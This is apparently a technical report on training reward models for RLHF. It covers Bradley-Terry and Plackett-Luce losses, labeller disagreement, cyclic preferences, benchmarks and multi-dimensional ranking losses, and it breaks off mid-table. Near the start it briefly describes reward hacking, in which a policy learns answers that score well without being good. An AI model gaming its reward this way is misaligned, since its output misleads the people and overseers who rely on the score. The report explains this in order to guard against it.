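# Multi-Dimensional Ranking Losses and Scalar Bradley-Terry Training for Reward Models

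## How reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model, usually an adapted language model, scores answers to prompts. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. In this report, a scalar reward model is the usual kind, which gives each answer one overall score. Other reward models give each answer several scores, one for each quality people judge, such as correctness, clarity or safety. The two kinds differ mainly in their loss, the quantity that training minimises.

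### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model by sampling its answers and scoring them with the reward model. In this last step, the language model is called the policy. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers for the first step, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the second and 31,000 prompts without human labels for the third. Labellers preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from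 the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble its training data, and a policy under enough pressure will produce answers that score well without being good. This is reward hacking. The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

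Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more likely during reinforcement learning. The logarithm's average over the current policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers choose the weight $\beta$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it at 0.001 for Anthropic's early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

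Developers put the reward to use in several ways, of which three recur in the literature on reward models.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method of both the OpenAI and the Anthropic work, compares an answer's reward with the reward that a second network, the value function, predicted, and makes better-than-predicted answers more likely and worse-than-predicted ones less likely. It also clips each update, which limits how much the policy gains from moving far on one batch of answers.
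- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the value function: it samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely, again with clipping.
- Best-of-n sampling changes no weights: the policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them and the system returns the highest. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly used n = 16 when they collected comparisons with it.

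Lambert divides the training that developers now do after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers use learned reward models mostly in preference training, where a program cannot check the results.

### From a preference to a loss

The usual loss comes from a statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at

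$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network more naturally produces a score that can take any value, positive or negative. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his book, gets from one to the other by writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

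where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the scores under which the observed choices were most probable. That means maximising the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, or, with the sign changed, minimising the following quantity over all comparisons:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

with $r_c$ the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. Some papers write it as $\log(1 + e^{r_r - r_c})$, which is the same thing.

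If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the difference is 1, so the model's probability that a labeller prefers A is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the labeller chose B, which had a probability of 0.269, the loss is 1.313. For any pair, these two losses differ by exactly the score difference. At a difference of 5, the loss is 0.007 when the label agrees with the scores and 5.007 when it does not, so a wrong label produces a large loss when the model scores the two answers far apart.

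The gradient gives the direction and size of the correction:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_c} = -\bigl(1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_r} = 1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The gradient has the same magnitude for both scores. In the example, this magnitude is 0.269 if the labeller chose A and 0.731 if the labeller chose B. When the scores differ by 5 and the label agrees with the model, it is 0.007. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect on it, and most of the learning comes from close pairs and pairs it orders wrongly.

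The gradient from a single comparison never reaches zero. If labellers always preferred A, the loss would keep shrinking as the two scores moved apart. The score difference has a finite best value only when labellers disagree. If 73.1% of them choose A, that value is 1. The difference therefore represents how reliably people prefer one answer, which may not match how much better that answer is. Bai and colleagues tested this interpretation on held-out comparisons. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

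Researchers have modified the formula to account for labelling errors and preference strength. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes however large the difference is. This keeps the probability of either choice from falling below 0.05 and limits the loss on a single wrong label to about 3. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in the loss, so that a strongly preferred answer needs a larger lead in score. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after its benefit diminished with scale. Bai and colleagues also asked for preference strength, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

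### Why a constant changes nothing

The loss contains scores only as differences. If every answer to a prompt gains the same constant $c$, then

$$\sigma\bigl((r_c + c) - (r_r + c)\bigr) = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

and neither the probability nor the loss moves. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, since each comparison involves two answers to one prompt. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102 and 101, and nothing in the loss ensures that a 2 on a cooking question means the same as a 2 on a coding question. Multiplication is another matter. Doubling both scores in the example raises the probability from 0.731 to 0.881.

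Developers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to zero mean and constant spread because the comparisons left the position of the rewards undetermined. The choice does not affect best-of-n sampling, since adding a constant to every score does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest. GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean, but in PPO the value function has to learn it.

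### The network and its history

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector for each, its internal representation of the text up to that point. The last layer normally converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token. To build InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer from the instruction-tuned model and trained the network to output a single number. Reward models usually compute this number with a small linear layer, called a head, which multiplies each entry of the vector at the answer's last token by a learned weight and adds up the results. Training to reduce the loss adjusts the head and, typically, the language model beneath it. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters because training at 175 billion could be unstable.

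A network can have more than one head. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes a DeepMind dialogue agent, combines a single linear head for the Bradley-Terry score with other heads that classify whether the agent's claims are plausible and supported by evidence. The other heads use a classification loss, so the network does not rank responses on several dimensions, but its architecture would need little change to support this.

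The statistics are much older than language models. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and people judge more easily with few samples at a time. He and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had proposed it for chess in 1929, as Bradley acknowledges, and chess players' Elo ratings rest on the same idea; a reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Thurstone's older model, which uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, gives very similar results. The assumption that all items lie on one scale matters more than the choice of curve. Four products form six pairs, and the model must fit all six probabilities with three free numbers. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, it usually fits. When it doesn't, one of the products often has a characteristic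 that the others lack, and judges may be responding to that.

Christiano and colleagues brought the method to deep reinforcement learning. Their labellers watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. In some of these domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores. The reward model scored each moment, and the sum over a clip replaced the single score in the formula above. Human feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Later work extended the approach to text, where the policy writes a whole answer and receives one reward at the end. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions, and Bai and colleagues to open-ended conversation.

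The Anthropic data already contained two dimensions, helpfulness and harmfulness. Some crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The first batch held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues reversed the harmfulness choices and trained their main reward models on the mixture, so each model gave an answer a single score even though the data had been collected separately for each dimension.

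### Dimensions, ratings and longer rankings

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. Answer A gives about 70 °C and explains the effect of air pressure in a long paragraph. Answer B is just "About 85 °C." A is more correct, but B is shorter. A labeller asked which is better overall will probably choose A, though the choice would be harder if B's error were smaller and A's paragraph longer. The choice also depends on the labeller's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

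Real systems show the same divergence. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) computes Elo scores for language models from all comparisons, then again from only those decided by a particular preference. GPT-4 came first overall but third on conciseness, where the weaker GPT-3.5 led and PaLM 2 fell from sixth to fourteenth. These models are old, and the paper ranks chat systems rather than training a reward model, but the results show that an overall ranking can differ greatly from the rankings on individual preferences.

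People can record more than an overall label in several ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. One way is to rank the answers on each dimension. For the Everest pair, the labeller gives two dimension labels, A over B on correctness and B over A on brevity, and a reward model with two scores per answer can be trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on each. Davidson and Bradley's *Multivariate Paired Comparisons* extended the original model to comparisons on several characteristics long before anyone applied it to language models.

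Raters grade one answer at a time. On a scale from 0 to 4, answer A might receive 4 for correctness and 1 for brevity, while B receives 1 for correctness and 4 for brevity. A model usually learns such attribute ratings by regression, which penalises the squared difference between its score and the rating. Adding a constant to every score does matter here, because a model that scores every answer 1 point too high is wrong about all of them. Many results that papers report for multi-dimensional reward models come from this kind of regression, so they aren't direct evidence about ranking losses.

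A labeller can also rank more than two answers at once. This adds answers and leaves the number of dimensions at one. Suppose a third answer, C, gives the right temperature with no explanation, and the labeller's overall order is A, C, B. The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all three answers and then the better of the remaining two:

$$P(A \succ C \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_B}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C} + e^{r_B}}$$

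With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two factors are 0.665 and 0.731, the probability of the whole ranking is 0.486 and the loss is 0.721. With two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert gives Starling, an early open chat model, as an example of this loss in use. Ouyang and colleagues also collected rankings, with 4 to 9 answers per prompt, but split them into pairs, which gives 6 comparisons for 4 answers and 36 for 9. When they shuffled these pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all pairs from a prompt in one batch and dividing the loss by the number of pairs stopped the overfitting.

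### What the benchmarks measure

The simplest test of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In an experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Such figures are hard to compare between laboratories because each uses its own prompts and labellers.

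Lambert and others built RewardBench, which his chapter calls the first benchmark for reward models. Each item consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, drawn from ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model gives the better answer a higher score, so guessing yields 50%. RM-Bench also measures accuracy this way, but on more closely matched answers. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error and varies the length and formatting of both. In the hardest condition, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that has learned to favour long, well-formatted text will score it higher.

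RewardBench 2 updates the original with new prompts, most of which have one right answer and three wrong ones, lowering the accuracy of random guessing on them to 25%. RMB covers a wider range of everyday uses and tests whether a reward model can pick the best answer from both pairs and lists. Lambert's chapter also lists extensions to other languages (M-RewardBench), to answers that draw on retrieved documents (RAG-RewardBench), to reworded inputs (reWordBench) and to agents (Agent-RewardBench).

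These accuracy tests require a single score for each answer. A reward model that produces a reward profile, a list of scores on all dimensions, must therefore combine those scores into one number using an aggregation rule. Its benchmark result then depends on both the scores and the rule, and a poor result does not show which is at fault.

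## What a single score can and cannot distinguish

A reward model's resolution is the set of differences between answers that its output reflects. If two answers to a prompt get the same output, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning treat them alike. A scalar reward model gives each answer a single number. In the Everest example, it might score both answers at 1.5 because A's correctness offsets B's brevity. A reward profile would show A ahead on correctness and B ahead on brevity.

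The Bradley-Terry model also constrains how the scores relate to each other. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other, so A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. If 60% of labellers prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the model has to predict that 69.2% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 95% or 40%, no three scores fit all three results.

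### When labellers disagree

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and let $d$ be A's score minus B's. The average loss over many such labels is

$$L(d) = -0.6 \log \sigma(d) - 0.4 \log\bigl(1 - \sigma(d)\bigr)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, at $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$.

Very different populations can produce the same fitted score difference between two answers, A and B. Every labeller might have only a weak preference and pick A 60% of the time. Or 60% of labellers might care only about correctness and always pick A, while 40% care only about brevity and always pick B. The fitted difference is 0.405 and the average loss is 0.673 in both cases, but in the divided population at least 40% of labellers will firmly dislike whichever answer the policy learns to give. If each labeller gives one anonymous label, the data on this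 pair are also identical, so no loss could separate the two populations from this pair alone. To tell them apart, developers would need repeated labels from the same people, labels that state which quality they concern, or patterns across many pairs.

The Bradley-Terry formula can describe labellers who disagree with each other but always make the same choice themselves, or labellers whose own choices vary randomly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive it from the first kind. Each labeller adds a personal bias to each answer's true value $r$ and picks the answer with the higher total. If the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, the share of labellers who pick A over B is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. Sun et al. note that the formula can also be derived by placing the randomness in each comparison.

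Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for any information that affects the labels but does not reach the reward model. It may be the labeller's identity, the quality the labeller was judging or even the day of the week. They worked out what order the Bradley-Terry loss produces when there is hidden context, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a model that can fit any scores. The order follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each alternative by its average probability of beating the others:

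$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$. The result follows because the gradient is zero at the minimum of the loss, which makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so answers that win more often get higher scores.

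The Borda count can rank one answer above another that a majority prefers. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to these results scores B 0.305 above A, which predicts that 57.6% of labellers prefer B, although 60% prefer A. Without C in the data, A would score 0.405 above B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

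The loss also leaves out how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot for college applicants learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to each of the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a slight nuisance, and +10 to each of the rest. Its average value is +1.2, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so leaving it out scores 1.386 higher. A regression on the users' own valuations would recover the average, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can do so in every case. They also point out that labellers can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count.

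Disagreement distorts the ranking less when it is spread evenly across answers. If people's deviations from the average value are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, the Bradley-Terry order matches the order of average values, except for some unusual distributions. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people more than others do, such as answers about grants or answers that comply with a harmful request.

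Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the Anthropic comparisons, in which labellers judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. Which quality they judged is hidden context for a scalar model trained on both kinds of comparison. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry loss to train scalar models on each kind separately and on both together. They then collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

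They also trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, with the loss

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2 + s_r^2}}\right)$$

where $c$ and $r$ mark the chosen and rejected answers and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ moves every prediction about an answer towards 50%, which suits an answer that some labellers always pick and others always reject. The other version learns a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Both are ranking losses, and both allow a cautious rule that judges each answer by the lowest 1% point of its distribution. An answer with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 then counts as −0.33 and loses to one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3, which counts as 0.80.

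| Model | Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley-Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

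Without the cautious rule, the distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the plain scalar model, so the improvement came from penalising contested answers. The experiment tested scores on prepared pairs and did not train a policy. A distribution also shows that labellers disagree about an answer but not which quality they disagree about, which a developer would need to know to change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

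### When preferences form a cycle

Even one consistent labeller can make choices that no single score fits. Suppose three answers are rated on correctness, clarity and brevity, with A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). The labeller prefers whichever answer wins on more dimensions. A beats B on correctness and brevity, B beats C on correctness and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A scalar model would need $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$, which is impossible. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, with a loss of 0.693, even though the labeller's rule determines every choice.

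Scoring the dimensions separately does not by itself solve this problem. The three profiles each add up to 6, so summing ties the answers, and any other rule that scores each profile on its own either ranks the answers or ties them. To reproduce the labeller's choices, the rule has to compare two profiles directly. The same cycle arises if three equal groups of labellers each care about a different dimension. Two thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so the Borda counts are equal.

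Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent cycles by giving each answer a vector. In the smallest version of their General Preference Model, answer $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the score of $i$ against $j$ is

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

The logistic function turns this score into a probability. Swapping the answers reverses the score's sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If $b$ is 1 for every answer, the score is $a_i - a_j$ and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. For vectors of length 1 at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the score is $\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$, which allows cycles. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each with a score of 0.866 and a probability of 70.4%. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the score by 0.1 before applying the logistic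 function, which raises the probability above 99.9%. The example with A, B and C represents a cycle with two numbers per answer, although *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) states that more than two are needed.

Larger versions use several such pairs of numbers, weight each pair according to the prompt and add up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per answer can reproduce any table of pairwise scores between $k$ answers. The General Preference Model processes each answer once. Other preference models can also represent cycles by processing two answers together, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers, and the result can depend on which answer comes first.

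Zhang and colleagues trained the vector on overall labels with a logistic ranking loss. The loss does not assign any of the vector's numbers to correctness or brevity, so the vector is not a reward profile. They suggest that the pairs of numbers may come to represent such qualities without being assigned to them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the General Preference Model on cycles using four small datasets, of 216 to 363 items each, which they built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated attribute ratings. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty and B might beat C on helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices, and Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but any strict ranking of three answers in a cycle gets at most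 two of the three pairs right, or 66.7%. The test confirms that the model's vectors can represent a cycle, but it is little evidence of how often real labellers have cyclic preferences, because the changes of criterion created the cycles.

On RewardBench, the model averaged 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry training on the same data. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench does not test cycles, so being able to represent them probably does not explain these gains.

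The cost of the vector is that an answer no longer has a reward of its own. A score exists only between two answers, so a developer cannot accept an answer because it scores above 2, or store its score and compare it with another answer's later. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting preferences as a constant-sum game between two players, where one side gains exactly what the other loses. To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ answers to a prompt and average each answer's score against all of them:

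$$\hat{s}(i) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(i \succ k)$$

This average is also one number per answer, but it changes with the policy. If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, the average for each is 0. If it writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, the averages are 0 for A, −0.217 for B and 0.217 for C. Training then favours C, but once C is common, B becomes the best reply. Such a game may have no single best answer, and its solution is a mixture of answers that no other policy beats on average.

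Zhang and colleagues also trained policies and compared their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. Policies trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley-Terry rewards in all 12 settings judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Their answers were also longer, and after a correction for length, these policies did worse than the Bradley-Terry policies in 10 of the 12 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vectors may better capture the value of comprehensive answers, but a bias towards length would produce the same pattern.

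### Getting more from one score

A reward model may only need to rank answers correctly to choose among them. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks any two answers the same way as their true rewards. Its scores are then an increasing function of the true rewards, so best-of-n sampling returns the same answer whether it uses the scores or the true rewards. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model does not need accurate probabilities, and that the Bradley-Terry loss is only one way to learn the order. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that learns from answers one at a time, treating each chosen answer as a win and each rejected answer as a loss. The score is the predicted log-odds of winning. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs with six base models and two datasets, and report that the classifiers are effective.

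The argument works well for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. PPO and GRPO also use the sizes of the score differences, so two reward models that rank answers identically can train different policies. The argument also assumes that every answer has a true reward, which rules out cyclic preferences.

Sun and colleagues also propose comparing answers to different prompts, which would connect the scores across prompts. They expect this to improve the labels too, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and labellers order such pairs more reliably. In their statistical model, labellers order 67.5% of pairs correctly at one level of variance in quality and 77.8% when the variance is four times as large.

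Labellers can also record how strongly they prefer an answer, and a scalar loss can use this without adding a dimension. Let $d$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $m$ be the strength of the preference, from 1 for slightly better to 3 for much better. The margin form, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts $m$ from $d$ inside the logistic function, while the scaled form multiplies the whole loss by $m$. The table compares the two forms at $m = 3$, and its gradient columns give the size of the correction to each score.

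| Form | Loss | Loss at $d=1$ | Gradient at $d=1$ | Gradient at $d=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $-\log \sigma(d)$ | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.007 |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(d - m)$ | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Scaled | $-m \log \sigma(d)$ | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.020 |

The scaled form has the same effect as entering the comparison three times, while the margin form keeps pushing the scores apart until the difference is well above 3. The two losses can also favour different responses when labellers disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers slightly prefer A, with strength 1, and 40% strongly prefer B, with strength 3. The scaled loss gives the two groups total weights of 0.6 and 1.2, so the best fit puts B ahead by 0.693. The margin loss keeps A ahead by 0.40, almost the same as without any strengths, because a single label's gradient can never exceed 1. The scaled form could therefore help the low-income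 students in the Pell Grant example if they reported strong preferences, but it would also give every labeller a reason to exaggerate.

Tie-aware losses add a third outcome for pairs that labellers consider equally good. One common version uses a threshold $\kappa$ above 0:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d - \kappa), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-d - \kappa), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)$$

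where $d$ is now A's score minus B's. With $d = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, A wins with probability 0.5, B wins with probability 0.119 and the remaining 0.381 goes to a tie. A tie label pulls the two scores together. The final scores still can't show why they are close: if every labeller calls a pair a tie, the best difference is 0, and if half firmly choose A and half firmly choose B, it is also 0.

*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for generated video with a tie-aware loss. Easy training pairs compared a real video with a generated one, and hard pairs compared two videos from the same generator. The loss kept widening the score gap on easy pairs, and the model came to rely on superficial signs that a video was generated, which made it less sensitive to small differences in quality. The paper therefore capped the gap on easy pairs at a running average of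 the gaps on hard pairs. Once an easy pair's gap exceeds the cap, the pair has no further effect on training.

Ordinal losses extend the tie-aware formula to labels on a graded scale, but the reward model still gives each answer one number. Thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3 produce five possible results: B much better, B better, tie, A better and A much better. At $d = 1$, their probabilities are 0.018, 0.101, 0.381, 0.381 and 0.119.

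*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the scale in the model's output instead. The model learns a probability for each of a finite set of ratings, and the probability that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

$$P(c \succ r) = \sum_{u} p_c(u) \sum_{v < u} p_r(v)$$

This is close to the score-level version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which also counts half of the probability of equal ratings. Both can represent the divided population from the 60% example. If answer A has a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 1, it wins 60% of comparisons against an answer that always gets a 5. It would also win 60% against an answer that always gets a 7, whereas an answer that people only mildly preferred to the 5 would usually lose to the 7. Comparing A with other answers can therefore reveal a division that doesn't show in the original pair.

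*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses labels of good, normal and bad to tie regions of the scale to absolute quality. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot do this because it does not set a zero point for the scores. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its main comparison uses different base models, so some of the gain may come from those models rather than the loss.

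The word "margin" means different things in these papers, so readers comparing results should check the formula. In Llama 2's loss, it is the amount subtracted from the score difference. Cheng and colleagues use "large-margin" for pairs whose answers differ greatly in quality, and the ordinal paper uses "margin sensitivity" for the ability to separate answers that differ only slightly.

### When one score is enough

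One score per answer is enough to rank answers if people's overall order of them is stable and transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The Bradley-Terry formula requires more, because it also fixes the probability that one answer beats another. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a linear part, which a single score can represent, and a cyclic part. It points out that preferences with a cyclic part can still be transitive.

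For example, suppose the linear part gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are then 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. A cyclic part of 0.5 adds 0.5 to each of the first two and subtracts 0.5 from the third, so all three become 1.5, and the true probability that the first answer in each pair is preferred is 81.8%. The Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the answers A, B, C, but it predicts 74.3% for A over B and for B over C, and 89.3% for A over C. Best-of-n sampling would make the right choice despite these errors. If the cyclic part were larger than 2, C would beat A and no ranking would match all three preferences.

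An order is stable if it stays the same when the labellers, their instructions or the purpose of the system change. Someone who wants a quick figure for the boiling point of water on Everest may accept a small error to get a shorter answer, while a student writing a physics report will not. A scalar model trained on both people's choices learns one compromise between them. If a developer later wants shorter answers, transforming the old scores cannot produce the new order, because answers with the same score can differ in length.

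## Ranking losses computed separately for each dimension

A developer who may later want shorter answers needs a reward model with a separate score for brevity. The most direct way to build one is to collect preference labels for each dimension, give the network one output per dimension, and train each output with its own Bradley-Terry loss. The model then returns a reward profile in which each score is learned from comparisons on a single quality.

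### The loss and one training step

Let $d_k$ be answer A's score minus answer B's score on dimension $k$, and let $y_k$ be 1 if the label on that dimension favours A and −1 if it favours B. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, m_k \log \sigma(y_k d_k)$$

The weight $w_k$ sets how much dimension $k$ counts in training. The mask $m_k$ is 1 if the pair has a usable label on that dimension and 0 otherwise. With one dimension, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

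Masks let developers train on incomplete data. For example, each Anthropic comparison has a label for helpfulness or for harmlessness but not both, so the mask removes one of the two loss terms for every pair. Developers can also mask a label when labellers disagreed about it. To keep the disagreement in the training data instead, they can include both possible labels, weighting A by the share $s_k$ of labellers who chose it and B by $1 - s_k$, as in the earlier 60% example.

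In a training step, the network reads the prompt with answer A and then with answer B, and computes an internal representation of each, $h_A$ and $h_B$. A linear head with weights $u_k$ turns these vectors into scores, so that $d_k = u_k \cdot (h_A - h_B)$. Let $e_k = 1 - \sigma(y_k d_k)$ be the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller did not choose. The gradient for the head is

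$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} = -w_k \, m_k \, y_k \, e_k \, (h_A - h_B)$$

The only label in this expression is the one on dimension $k$. A correctness label therefore updates the correctness head and leaves the others alone. The layers beneath the heads receive the sum over all dimensions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_A} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, m_k \, y_k \, e_k \, u_k$$

The gradient for $h_B$ is the same with the sign reversed. Because correctness and brevity scores depend on the same shared layers, a correctness label can change the brevity score of every answer, even when the labeled pair has no brevity label.

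### What the separate losses change

Suppose a labeller compares the two Everest answers on clarity as well as correctness and brevity, and prefers A on correctness and clarity but B on brevity. The reward model's score differences, A minus B, are 2 on correctness, 0.5 on clarity and −1 on brevity. The table compares the separate losses, each with a weight of 1, with a loss that fits only the average of the three scores to the overall label "A is better".

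| Dimension | Difference | Label | Loss | Push from the separate loss | Push from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | A | 0.127 | 0.119 towards A | 0.126 towards A |
| Clarity | 0.5 | A | 0.474 | 0.378 towards A | 0.126 towards A |
| Brevity | −1 | B | 0.313 | 0.269 towards B | 0.126 towards A |

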